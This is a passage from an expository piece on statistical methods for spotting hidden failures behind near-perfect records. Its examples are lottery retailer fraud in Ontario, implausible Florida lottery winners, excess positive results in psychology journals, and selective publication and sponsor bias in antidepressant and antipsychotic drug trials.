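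For sellers to have even a 5 percent chance of 200 or more wins, they would have had to play enough for their expected number of wins to be about 177. The last column below gives the spending this would require.

| Number of sellers | Basis | Expected prizes at 1.5 times average spending | Spending needed, compared with an average adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,050 | CBC survey | 35 | 7.7 times |
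| 60,000 | OLG executive's testimony | 57 | 4.6 times |
| 101,174 | OLG, current sellers | 96 | 2.7 times |
| 140,217 | OLG, with former sellers | 134 | 2.0 times |

On the first three counts, sellers would have had to spend far more than the 1.5 or 1.9 times that the surveys found. On the last, the OLG's defence nearly works. Combining 140,217 sellers with its figure of 1.9 gives about 171 expected prizes, and the probability of 200 or more is then about 1.6 percent. Rosenthal got a similar probability, 1.5 percent, in his own worst case, which assumed that there were 101,174 sellers and that they under-reported their spending as badly as the general public did. These probabilities are still low enough to be suspicious, but they are far higher than one in a trillion trillion trillion trillion.

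The breakdown of the wins is harder to explain away. If there had been 140,217 sellers, store owners would have accounted for at most 19 percent of sellers' spending, yet they won about 31 percent of sellers' major prizes. Rosenthal put the chance of this at about 1 in 24,000. Sellers also won about 61 major prizes in instant games, when only 16 would be expected even with the inflated count of sellers. A preference for instant games could explain some of that gap, but to explain all of it, sellers would have needed to spend about 4.6 times as much on them as the average adult. *Statistics and the Ontario Lottery Retailer Scandal* (Rosenthal, 2013) reports that independent convenience stores had about a fifth of the sellers but 53 percent of the insider wins that the OLG had identified.

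OLG employees provide a comparison group, since they presumably know the games but don't check customers' tickets. They won about 5 major prizes, close to the 4.6 Rosenthal expected. This is weak evidence against the theory that inside knowledge was enough to win more often, because a group expected to win at twice the average rate would still have five or fewer wins about one time in ten.

The figure of 200 was probably too low, because the OLG recorded a seller's win only if the claimant admitted to being a seller. A later forensic audit found that sellers had won far more prizes than the original records showed.

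### What the Ombudsman and the police found

Ontario's Ombudsman, André Marin, investigated the OLG and hired his own statistician, who agreed with the OLG's experts that the data were unreliable but thought the OLG could use a calculation like Rosenthal's as a warning sign of fraud. In *A Game of Trust*, Marin (2007) blamed the OLG for keeping such poor records.

His main evidence came from the OLG's files and doesn't depend on how much sellers play. In 2003 and 2004 the OLG identified five suspicious major claims by insiders and refused only one. In the largest, a woman claiming $12.5 million declared that she had no brother and no connection to any retailer. The OLG discovered that her brother was the retailer whose terminal had issued the ticket, but still paid her after the ticket expired. In another case it found 67 instant tickets at one shop with faint scratches, a sign that somebody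 had been looking for winners before selling the rest. In August 2004 a senior official suspended all investigations of insider wins.

Hafiz Malik, a convenience store owner, pleaded guilty in December 2009 to cashing a $5.7 million ticket that belonged to four friends, and was sentenced to one year in prison. In September 2010 police arrested the woman who had collected the $12.5 million, along with her father and a sibling. The OLG asked the real owners to come forward, and hundreds of people responded. In January 2011 it paid $14.8 million, including interest, to seven construction workers who could correctly describe how they bought their tickets.

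Some sellers were stealing major prizes, as suspected, but it is still unclear how many. Rosenthal's estimate based on 60,000 sellers implied about 143 excess wins. In the Ombudsman of Ontario's *Edited transcript of press conference by Ombudsman André Marin* (2007), Marin told reporters that his office had pieced together five cases of lying retailers in 90 days, worth about $15 million. Insiders had collected about $100 million in all, some of it certainly won honestly.

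The California lottery used a more direct test, much like a known-bad case. It made fake winning tickets and sent an undercover investigator to have shops check them. Most sellers were honest, but some told him the tickets had lost and then tried to claim the prizes themselves. This test catches individual thieves without requiring an estimate of how often they play.

### How much a Florida winner must have spent

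Lawrence Mower, a reporter at the Palm Beach Post, had the names of everyone who had claimed a Florida Lottery prize of $600 or more. Ten people had each claimed more than 80 such prizes. *Some People Have All the Luck* (Arratia, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2015), which Mower co-wrote, examines which of the ten could have been honest gamblers.

The number of prizes alone doesn't show whether a repeat winner cheated. Suppose a gambler spends $175,000, the value of a house, on $1 tickets that each have a 6 in 10,000 chance of paying $800. He loses 52 cents per ticket on average, so if he spends all his winnings on more tickets, he can expect to buy about 337,000 tickets and win about 202 prizes before he runs out of money. That would put him among the most frequent winners in Florida's history.

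Arratia and colleagues therefore asked how little a person could have spent. One of the ten, Louis Johnson, claimed 252 prizes, including 57 of $5,000 for matching all four digits in a game called Play 4. A $1 ticket has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning that prize, so 57 wins take 570,000 tickets on average. If Johnson had bought only 175,000 tickets, he should have expected 17.5 wins, and his chance of at least 57 would have been about 6.3 × 10^−14.

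But somebody has to be the luckiest player in Florida, and a reporter will naturally notice that person. To allow for this, Arratia and colleagues imagined that all 19 million people in the state had each bought 175,000 tickets. The chance that any of them would win 57 times is at most 19 million × 6.3 × 10^−14, or about 1.2 in a million. They then set a limit of just under one in a million and calculated that each person would have to buy at least about 174,000 tickets for the chance to reach it. If Johnson spent less than $174,000 on Play 4, the chance of anyone winning as often as he did would be less than one in a million, even if everyone in Florida had spent that much.

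This does not prove much by itself, because 57 prizes of $5,000 come to $285,000, which would more than cover the tickets. But Johnson had also won many scratch-off prizes. For a player of several games, the method multiplies together the chances of winning each game at least as often as the player did, and finds the cheapest possible mix of tickets for which the product reaches the limit. For Johnson, that mix would cost at least $2 million.

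Each step favours the gambler. Hardly anyone in Florida spends that much on lottery tickets, so only a tiny fraction of the 19 million could have matched Johnson.

### The smallest credible denominator

The same step works for other records in which the failures are hidden. One computes the smallest number of attempts that would make the record unsurprising, allowing for everyone else who might have attracted attention, and then asks whether anybody could plausibly have made that many. If not, luck and unreported failures can't explain the record.

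Whether selection could explain a perfect record depends on what somebody could have hidden. Suppose the driving school with 50 passes out of 50 has a true pass rate of 80 percent. If it can hide only whole groups of 50, it would need about 2.4 million candidates for an even chance of one perfect group, which is more than any driving school could enter. It would need only about 63 candidates if it could hide individual failures, and it would have to leave out 13 of them.

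Someone who could believably have bought enough tickets to explain their wins may still be a thief, since a person who steals one ticket has an ordinary record. If the number of tickets needed is unbelievable, that doesn't show what happened either. Arratia and colleagues acknowledge that Johnson could have been a rich man with a gambling problem.

### The man with 570 prizes

The most frequent winner on Mower's list was a man from Hollywood, Florida, whom the paper calls H. He had 570 prizes, more than twice as many as Johnson, and all but one were in Play 4. But Play 4 players can bet any whole number of dollars on one drawing, and the lottery records a winning $100 bet as 100 wins. Mower's newspaper paid the lottery to retrieve a sample of H's tickets, which suggested he had really won about six times, with bets of up to $212.

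With six wins instead of 570, the minimum spending falls to about $96,000. H had also collected $2.84 million, perhaps $1.85 million after tax. If he had spent all of that on Play 4, the chance of doing so well would have been at most about 1 in 625, which is believable for one gambler among many. His record looked the most suspicious because the lottery counted each dollar of a winning bet as a separate success.

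Arratia and colleagues concluded that H and one other person could have been lucky, but that the remaining eight had either spent implausible sums or were doing something improper. Some may have been sellers who stole tickets, as in Ontario, or people who bought winning tickets from others who did not want to claim them, often because the lottery would deduct unpaid child support or taxes from the prize. A ticket worth $1,000 sold for $500 to $600. Such a buyer's wins come from a large number of tickets, most of which lost and were bought by other people.

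Some of the suspects confessed to Mower that they had bought tickets in this way, which is a crime in Florida, and the lottery stopped sales at more than 30 stores. The paper's abstract includes the stronger claim that law enforcement confirmed the implausibly lucky gamblers were breaking the law, but the paper does not describe what investigators found about each of the eight.

### Small prizes and favourite shops

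Total spending overstates what gamblers lose, because they also win small prizes that leave no record. In *Algorithm for detection of illegal discounting in North Carolina Education Lottery*, Fu, Prothero and Hannig (2022) estimated that North Carolina players get back about 57 cents of every dollar they spend through prizes under $600. Even so, an average player loses roughly $4,400 overall for each $600 prize.

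Fu and colleagues also looked at where winning tickets were bought. Regular players tend to use a few shops, while somebody who buys other people's winning tickets may collect them from many. The researchers flagged nine people with both large estimated losses and an unusually wide spread of shops. The most frequent winner had 277 recorded prizes worth $601,000, but would probably have lost about $1.5 million if he or she had bought all the tickets. The loss was still about $950,000 near the luckiest end of 60,000 simulations, after an adjustment for the 4,320 players whose wins were spread over many shops. Two of the nine could have come out ahead by luck. Fu and colleagues report no confessions or convictions among the nine, so these cases remain suspicions.

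The test of shops would miss a clerk who steals from his own customers, because all his wins would come from one shop. That pattern has appeared again in Florida. Reporters at Fresh Take Florida examined nearly 1.5 million prizes of $600 or more from 2015 to 2025 and found roughly 70 people who had won at least 100 times, according to WUFT (2026). WUFT also reported that one man had claimed 47 of the 135 winning tickets sold at a store owned, according to public records, by a relative of his. The most frequent winner had cashed 358 scratch-off tickets, according to the Miami Herald's *Are people with ties to stores that sell Florida Lottery tickets gaming*.

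The winners who agreed to talk said they play a lot and are lucky, and nobody has accused them of wrongdoing. H's explanation would not account for one person's 358 wins, because each scratch-off ticket is a separate bet. Very heavy spending might explain them, but only that player's finances could show whether such spending is believable.

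## Positive results in psychology journals

Failed experiments in psychology are hard to count because journals publish so few of them. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology articles that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of them, compared with 44 percent of 71 Registered Reports, a type of article that a journal agrees to publish before the results exist.

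For a Registered Report, researchers send the journal their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before doing the study. If peer reviewers approve, the journal accepts the article in principle, whatever the results. After the study, reviewers check how well the researchers followed their plan, as *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* explains. This makes result selection much harder, because the journal can't reject a study for failing to support its hypothesis and the researchers can't substitute another hypothesis unnoticed. Psychology journals took up the format in 2013, but Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace a prototype to a parapsychology journal of the mid-1970s.

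Anne Scheel described the counting method in a 2019 conference talk, *Positive result rates in psychology*, which used slightly fewer articles. She searched psychology and psychiatry journals from 2013 to 2018 for phrases such as "test the hypothesis", drew articles at random, and recorded whether the results supported the first hypothesis fully or in part. An earlier study using the same method had found 91.5 percent support in psychology, so the rate had not fallen.

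### The power ceiling

Even a true hypothesis often fails its test, because people vary and an experiment measures only some of them. This counts against one innocent explanation for the 96 percent, case selection, in which psychologists know their subject well enough to test only true hypotheses.

Statistical power is the probability that a study gets a statistically significant result when the effect it tests for is real. A result is usually called significant if one at least as strong would occur less than 5 percent of the time when there is no effect. Power rises with the size of the effect and the number of participants. If a treatment raises scores by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect, an experiment with two groups of 32 people will detect it about half the time. With 64 people in each group, the experiment will detect it about 80 percent of the time, a common target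 for power.

If t is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, the expected share of positive results is

t × power + (1 − t) × false-positive rate.

With the false-positive rate at 5 percent, this gives the following shares.

| True hypotheses | Power | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 42.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

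When every hypothesis is true, the second term disappears and the share of positive results equals the power. With 80 percent power, the share therefore can't exceed 80 percent, however well psychologists choose their hypotheses. To reach 96 percent honestly, they would need to test only true hypotheses with average power of 96 percent, which takes about 110 people per group for a medium-sized effect. Scheel points out that psychology is notorious for low power.

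The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how many failures are missing. In the best case, with every hypothesis true and 80 percent power, 100 studies produce 80 successes and 20 failures. For 96 percent of the published results to be successes, journals could publish only about three of those 20 failures. If half the hypotheses are true, they could publish only about one failure in 32.

The ceiling applies only to a single test, and Scheel counted partial support as support. If an article tests a true hypothesis in two independent ways, each with 80 percent power, at least one test succeeds 1 − 0.2² = 96 percent of the time. Some of the excess may therefore come from generous scoring, which is a mild judging bias. But Scheel scored Registered Reports by the same rule, so generous scoring can't explain the gap between the two formats unless ordinary articles test each hypothesis in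 more ways.

### Whether Registered Reports are a fair comparison

Many Registered Reports repeat earlier studies, often because somebody doubts the original finding. In Scheel's 2019 count, 42 of the 68 Registered Reports contained a replication, while none of the ordinary articles did. The Registered Reports with a replication supported their first hypothesis 36 percent of the time and those without one 54 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even 54 percent is far below the rate in ordinary articles.

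Researchers may also save their riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, since the journal has promised to publish the study even if the hypothesis fails. By the formula, if Registered Reports have 90 percent power, a success rate of 44 percent means that about 46 percent of their hypotheses are true. If ordinary articles had the same power and 80 percent of their hypotheses were true, their success rate should be 73 percent. Riskier hypotheses could therefore explain more than half of the gap between the two formats, leaving 23 percentage points unexplained.

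Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of study are otherwise similar. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers reviewed Registered Reports alongside ordinary articles on similar topics. They rated the two about equally novel and creative, and the Registered Reports more rigorous. This makes it unlikely that Registered Reports fail to support their hypotheses because the experiments are careless. It is weaker evidence about whether they test riskier hypotheses, since a novel hypothesis may still be likely to be true.

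Scheel cautioned in her talk that she had sampled the two groups differently and that an observational study can't rule out other differences between them. The 2021 article calls a reduction in publication bias or false positives "a plausible factor". *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistics, also says the comparison can't show which mechanism is responsible.

### Later comparisons

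O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, partly addressed the sampling problem by matching each of 170 Registered Reports from psychology, health and related fields to two ordinary articles. The Registered Reports again supported fewer of their hypotheses. She also found that articles with more positive results tended to be cited more, which gives authors and journals a reason to prefer them.

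The gap looks smaller in sports science. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, found support for the first hypothesis in 70 percent of Registered Reports and 86 percent of ordinary articles from the same journals and years. But they could find only ten Registered Reports, so a gap that large could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when they counted every hypothesis, at 54 percent against 79 percent, though the 41 hypotheses from Registered Reports still came from just ten articles.

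Preregistration alone seems to have less effect. A researcher who preregisters a study files the plan publicly in advance, but no journal has promised to print the result. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. Two earlier comparisons it cites did find a lower share (64 percent against 79, and 48 percent against 66), but both included Registered Reports among the preregistered studies.

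One reason may be that researchers don't keep to their plans. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024. Of the 134 preregistered articles with a hypothesis, 93 had registered either no hypothesis or a different one. Among articles with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45.5 percent of those that were preregistered and 56.7 percent of those that were not. If partial support counts, as it did in Scheel's study, these rates rise to about 72 and 85 percent.

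### Five successes out of five

Registered Reports reveal a problem in the literature as a whole, but a reader usually wants to know about a particular article. In *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007) proposed a way to look for missing failures using only the published results. The analyst estimates the effect size from the published studies, then calculates each study's power to detect an effect of that size. The sum of these powers is the expected number of significant results. If the actual number is much higher, something is probably wrong. Ioannidis and Trikalinos found a clear or possible excess in six of eight large meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies.

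Gregory Francis, a psychologist at Purdue University, began applying the test to individual psychology articles in 2012. Suppose an article reports five experiments, each with a p-value of 0.049, just under the 5 percent limit. If the true effect is as large as the one observed, each experiment has a power of about 50 percent, meaning that a repeat would fall under the limit about half the time. The analyst should expect two or three successes, and the chance of five is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent.

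All five experiments in this article succeeded, which is suspicious even though any one success could be luck. Francis treats a probability below 10 percent as a warning. Even four such experiments would meet that criterion, because the chance that all four succeed is 6.25 percent.

One of the real examples in *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias* (Francis, 2013) is an article that claimed clockwise movement makes people more open to novelty. In one experiment, people took jellybeans from a rotating tray, and those whose tray turned clockwise chose more unusual flavours. All four experiments in the article succeeded, with estimated powers of 52.6, 57.3, 51.4 and 50.3 percent. Francis multiplies these to get a 7.8 percent chance that all four would succeed.

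The test is usually lenient, so that may be more unlikely than it sounds. When authors hide their failures, the remaining studies exaggerate the effect, which leads the analyst to overestimate the studies' power and underestimate how unlikely their run of successes is. Francis simulated 10,000 honest, fully reported sets of experiments like those on clockwise movement, and the test flagged only 17.

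Lakens and Etz (2017), in *Too True to be Bad*, argue that we should expect mixed results from a series of honest studies, and that such results often support the hypothesis. For example, four studies with 80 percent power have a 41 percent chance of producing exactly three successes if the effect is real. If there is no effect, the chance is about 1 in 2,100. Three successes and one failure therefore favour a real effect by more than 800 to 1.

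### The dispute over Francis's targets

The psychologist Uri Simonsohn thought Francis had made the same mistake as the people he criticised. In *It Does Not Follow* (2012), he called the critiques "ironically biased by cherry picking". Francis had published them one at a time, nearly always about articles that failed the test, so some of those failures could be due to luck, like the rare streaks in Nakamura's long career.

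Francis admitted that his published critiques were a biased selection, but argued that each one concerns a single article, and that testing other articles doesn't change the chance of a false alarm for that one. He did not claim to know how common bias was across psychology. He also pointed out that anybody can test the published articles he passed over, while outsiders can't examine unpublished experiments.

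Francis is right about the chance of a false alarm, but the chance that a flagged article is biased also depends on what share of articles are honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles are biased and the test flags half of them. With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, it also flags 90 of the 900 honest articles, so most of the flagged articles are honest. With the rate in Francis's simulation, 17 in 10,000, it flags only one or two honest articles, and about 97 percent of the flagged articles are biased.

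Honest articles may also be scarcer than this example assumes. Simonsohn circulated a draft of his objection on a mailing list, in the thread *The Greg Francis critiques*. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replied that about 95 percent of psychology articles confirm their main hypothesis, so long series of experiments that passed Francis's test would be hard to find. Francis later tested articles from whole journals instead of choosing articles one at a time. The test flagged 36 of 44 articles in *Psychological Science* and 83 percent of those he examined in *Science*. Cherry-picking can't explain rates that high, although a flaw in the test could.

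Etz (2014), in *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?*, collects several reasons to think the test is faulty. For example, the psychologist Richard Morey showed that it can flag researchers who publish every experiment if they decide when to stop as the results come in. Suppose a team runs experiments with 40 percent power until one fails, then publishes all of them. If the fifth is the first to fail, the article reports four successes out of five. The test calculates an 8.7 percent chance of at least four successes and flags the article. However, such a team would reach a fifth experiment less than 3 percent of the time, so this stopping rule is unlikely to explain most of the articles that Francis flagged.

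Another difficulty is that the experiments in a set may measure effects of different sizes. The blog Replication Index warns that the test can falsely suggest bias if the analyst underestimates average power. Francis tries to avoid this by estimating each experiment's power separately when the methods differ, but he acknowledges that separate estimates make false alarms more common in large sets.

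### What a positive test can identify

Even when the test correctly detects an excess of successes, it doesn't show what the authors did to produce it. *Significance-chasing bias*, an earlier conference abstract by Ioannidis and Trikalinos, lists three possible causes: unpublished failures, flexible analysis and fabricated data. All three can produce the same published numbers.

Flexible analysis can produce positive results without any fabrication. A researcher who measures five unrelated outcomes has a 23 percent chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23). He can also keep adding participants until the result becomes significant, or write the hypothesis after seeing the data. If everybody wrote their hypotheses this way, every published hypothesis would succeed, even if no experiment were left unpublished. Francis thinks most authors do such things without realising the harm,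 sometimes because a reviewer asked them to.

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published evidence that people can sense future events, which comes close to a case where psychology's results are known to be wrong. Nine of his ten findings were significant. If precognition doesn't exist, a set of ten unbiased tests would produce at least nine significant results about twice in 100 billion attempts. His methods resembled those of other psychologists, so anyone who rejects his conclusion has reason to worry about theirs. The excess-significance test gave his results a probability of 5.8 percent, which is low enough to flag them but doesn't show how he got them.

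In two other cases, the researchers themselves revealed unpublished experiments. Emily Balcetis and David Dunning had reported five experiments suggesting that people see desirable objects as closer. They called Francis's critique a false alarm, but disclosed a sixth experiment that had narrowly missed significance. Jeff Galak and Tom Meyvis, who had published seven experiments, said they had five more with smaller effects, some of them not significant. These experiments might never have become known if Francis had not criticised the articles, whereas an unpublished drug trial may at least be in a regulator's files.

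Galak and Meyvis argued that their effect was still real when they combined all the experiments, and a test result that indicates bias can't refute this. With the sixth experiment included, Balcetis and Dunning's results also pass the test, with a probability of about 20 percent. Simonsohn similarly objected that the test detects bias but doesn't measure how much there is. If 100 experiments each have 97 percent power and all succeed, the test flags them because the chance of that is only about 5 percent, even though perhaps only three failures are missing. Francis replied that a reader can't know that only three are missing. If the true effect were about half as large as the published one, the same 100 successes could have come with 103 unpublished failures.

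## Drug trials run by the manufacturer

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works, and it usually runs or pays for the trials itself. It must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in its application and say beforehand how it will analyse the data. Afterwards it hands over the results, including raw data that FDA statisticians can re-analyse. The agency's files therefore contain a list of studies made before anyone knew their results, which psychology lacks.

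Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared those files with the medical journals. They looked at 74 company trials, with 12,564 patients in total, that tested 12 antidepressants against a placebo. The FDA had approved all 12 drugs between 1987 and 2004. Journals carried articles on 51 of the trials, and 48 of the articles (94 percent) presented a positive result. The FDA had judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51 percent) positive.

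### Where the failures went

The FDA judges a trial by its primary outcome, the main measure of success, which the company names in advance. The FDA judged 24 of the 74 trials negative. Turner and colleagues classed another 12 as questionable, for instance because the drug failed on its primary outcome but did well on several secondary ones.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Unpublished | Published as positive | Published as not positive |
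|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 1 | 37 | 0 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Negative | 24 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 74 | 23 | 48 | 3 |

Of the 36 trials that the FDA did not judge positive, 22 were never published, 11 were published as positive, and 3 were published as not positive.

The 11 converted trials are the more instructive group, because nobody could have found them by looking for missing articles. In each, the drug had failed on its primary outcome, and the article presented some other, positive result as though it were the main one. Nine of the articles left out the primary result, and two gave it less prominence. The switch could be confirmed because the original plan was on file, whereas in psychology outsiders can usually only suspect one.

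Both counts involve some judgement. Few of the articles named a primary outcome, so Turner and colleagues used the first comparison reported in the results. They also ignored articles that covered several trials, so a few of the "unpublished" trials had appeared in those articles. The unpublished trials were typically about as large as the published ones, with medians of 146 and 153 patients. It is unknown whether companies never submitted the results or journals rejected them.

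The selection made the drugs look better than they were. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations. It averaged 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was about a third too high. For individual drugs the excess ranged from 11 to 69 percent. The FDA's data for the published trials alone give an average of 0.37, so roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 inflation came from trials that were never published and 0.04 from the way articles reported the rest.

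### Why working drugs failed half their trials

The FDA's figure of 51 percent is close to what one would expect if all 12 drugs had a modest effect, so it doesn't show that antidepressants barely work. The median trial had about 148 patients. If it divided them equally between drug and placebo, and the true effect was 0.31, its power was about 47 percent.

Turner and colleagues found that each of the 12 antidepressants beat placebo when they combined its trials. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs*, a later analysis of 522 published and unpublished trials, found the same for all 21 drugs it covered, though the effects were mostly modest.

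Anyone who calculated the trials' power could also have seen that the published record contained more successes than expected. If the effect had really been 0.41, as the journals implied, a typical trial would have had about 70 percent power, and about 36 of the 51 trials should have succeeded, instead of 48. Francis applied this same check, the excess-significance test, to psychology articles.

Turner and colleagues used only drugs that won approval, so the 74 trials they took from the FDA's list exclude any drug that did so badly that its maker gave up on it. The success rate across all the antidepressants that companies tested in this period was probably lower than 51 percent.

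### Four newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. There were 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and the FDA again judged half of the trials positive. All 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, 7 were published as failures and 6 were not published. The remaining 2 were published only in a joint article that pooled their data, handled dropouts with a method other than the planned one, and reported a significant benefit.

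So companies reported 47 percent of the failures openly, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs (4 out of 37 in the 2022 paper, slightly revised from 3 out of 36 in 2008). The drugs' apparent benefit was also inflated by half as much, with an effect of 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data.

A second analysis kept only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Both figures were then 0.33, with no inflation. This result is less reassuring because the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, so keeping only those doses excludes many of the failures.

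The averages also hide large differences between drugs. For the two newest, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, every trial was published with the result the FDA had recorded. Vilazodone had a perfect record in the journals because both published trials succeeded, but its maker had also sent the FDA five trials that failed. One review that used the FDA's files called those five "astonishingly unfavorable". The articles on vilazodone's main trials gave doctors no reason to suspect that the failed trials existed.

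### Each company's drug wins

A placebo trial shows whether a drug works at all. Doctors choosing between drugs also want head-to-head trials, which compare two active drugs. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected such trials for the newer antipsychotics, drugs used mainly for schizophrenia.

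They took 30 abstracts of trials that a drug company had funded, replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B", and removed the doses. Two physicians who did not know the sponsors then rated which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians agreed every time, and in 27 of the 30 abstracts they picked the sponsor's drug. If both drugs had an even chance in every trial, the sponsors would do that well about once in 240,000 attempts.

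The paper shows that when different companies tested the same two drugs, the winner tended to change with the sponsor. Eli Lilly, which makes olanzapine, and Janssen, which makes risperidone, had each published a trial of the pair that favoured its own product. The paper's title describes a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the comparisons it sorts by sponsor don't include quetiapine against olanzapine.

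Olanzapine can't be both better and worse than risperidone for the same patients, at the same doses, on the same measure. So either some of the conclusions were wrong, or the trials differed in their patients, doses or measures in ways that favored the sponsor's drug. Either way, a reader who knows only that the sponsor's drug won has learned little about which drug to take.

The contradictions don't show which drug is better, or that anybody reported a false number. Honest trials can even find that drug A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, if each company measures what its own drug does well. One drug may control symptoms best, another may cause the fewest movement problems, and a third may cause the least weight gain.

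Combining the trials gives a ranking, at least for symptoms. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone, and both reduced them more than quetiapine, which contradicts the circle's third claim, that quetiapine beats olanzapine. The analysis included several checks for bias, but pooling can't remove a bias that most of the trials share.

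An independent sponsor has no reason to favour one drug, but its trial can still use doses that give one an advantage. The US National Institutes of Health paid for a large trial, known as CATIE, in which olanzapine again looked somewhat more effective but had the worst metabolic side effects. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports that critics attributed olanzapine's lead to its dose. Patients on ziprasidone took an average of 112.8 milligrams a day, 30 percent below the amount usually considered equivalent to the olanzapine dose.

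### How the design can favour one drug

The simplest way for a manufacturer to avoid losing to a rival's drug is never to test against it. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* examined 577 trials involving 15 companies with large research programmes. In 67 percent of them, every treatment compared belonged to one company. Many were placebo trials or compared doses of one drug, but the share was still 47 percent in the other trials, which used an active treatment as the control. This is case selection, and it can't be detected from the win rate.

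A company that does test a rival's drug must choose the dose. Risperidone works best at moderate doses, and larger ones add side effects without helping more. Heres and colleagues found that trials by its own maker used 2 to 6 milligrams a day, or less for elderly patients, while competitors consistently used more. Some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 milligrams, and some set a minimum of 4, so doctors could not go lower if side effects appeared. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, although 20 was the most effective dose.

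Evidence on clozapine provides some outside support for this concern. Heres and colleagues complained that several trials gave less than 400 milligrams of it a day to patients whose illness had resisted treatment. In the later meta-analysis, clozapine beat risperidone only at doses above 400 milligrams a day.

How quickly a drug reaches its working dose also matters. Doctors have to raise the dose of some antipsychotics in steps, while others can start at full dose. A short trial may end when the slower drug has barely reached its working dose. But raising the dose faster may cause more side effects, so no schedule is obviously fair to both drugs.

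The choice of patients can have a similar effect. By the time newer drugs came to trial, risperidone had been on sale for more than five years. Some patients had already tried it without success, and researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded them. A trial that includes these patients selects cases unfavorable to the rival drug, because it partly tests risperidone on people it has already failed to help.

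A sponsor also chooses what to measure. A trial that compares weight gain with that of a drug known for causing it will predictably favor the sponsor's drug. Heres and colleagues also found reports that described the advantages of the sponsor's drug in detail but mentioned its disadvantages only in a sentence at the end, or not at all. Some companies presented the same trial at several conferences under different first authors, which can make one success look like several independent ones.

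Nobody has shown that these choices produced the 27 wins. Heres and colleagues call their analysis speculative and say that only rerunning a trial without the suspect feature could show whether that feature mattered. They consider most of the problems subtle and do not suspect the companies of setting out to mislead. One easy step they suggest is for the sponsor to ask the rival company what dose of its drug to use.

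Makers of competing drugs rarely fund a trial together. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues, 2015) examined 319 head-to-head trials from 2011, each with at least 100 participants. Companies had funded 182 of them, but the makers of two competing drugs both paid for the comparison in only three. Head-to-head trials therefore almost never have the two opposed parties that a court relies on.

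### Passing without being better

In the study by Flacco and colleagues, company-funded trials with a non-inferiority or equivalence design came closest to a perfect record. Of these 57 trials, 55 (96.5 percent) reached the result the sponsor wanted.

An ordinary head-to-head trial is a superiority trial, in which the new drug succeeds only if it does significantly better than the old one. In a non-inferiority trial, the new drug succeeds if it is not worse by more than a margin that the researchers fix in advance. In an equivalence trial, the difference must stay within the margin in both directions. Non-inferiority trials are useful because a drug that works about as well as the standard treatment may be worth having if it is safer or cheaper.

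Suppose the standard drug lowers a symptom score by 10 points more than placebo does, and the margin is 4 points. The trial estimates the difference between the two drugs with a standard error of 1 point, so the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2 points either side of the estimate. The new drug passes if this interval excludes a deficit of 4 points or more. The table shows its chance of passing.

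| New drug's true effect | Superiority trial | Non-inferiority, 4-point margin | Non-inferiority, 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point better | 17% | over 99% | 85% |
| Same | 2.5% | 98% | 52% |
| 1 point worse | 0.2% | 85% | 17% |
| 2 points worse | under 0.1% | 52% | 2.5% |

A new drug that is exactly as good as the old one almost always fails a superiority trial but almost always passes a non-inferiority trial with the wide margin. A drug with a tenth less benefit than the old one still passes the non-inferiority trial 85 percent of the time. Narrowing the margin to 2 points, with the same drug and patients, reduces that to 17 percent.

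The 4-point margin is realistic. Heres and colleagues found antipsychotic trials in which a new drug could pass by keeping just over 60 percent of the comparator's effect, which they thought hardly acceptable. If each new generation of drugs were slightly less effective than the previous one, a series of successful trials could even end with a drug that barely works.

The design therefore makes a near-perfect record much less surprising than it is in psychology. If all 57 drugs were exactly as good as their comparators and each trial had 90 percent power, the chance of at least 55 successes would be about 7 percent. With 80 percent power, it would be about 1 in 2,900. With 98 percent power, as in the wide-margin example, 55 or more successes would be the normal result, so judging the record requires knowing the margins. The chance would also be higher if the drugs were slightly better than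 their comparators.

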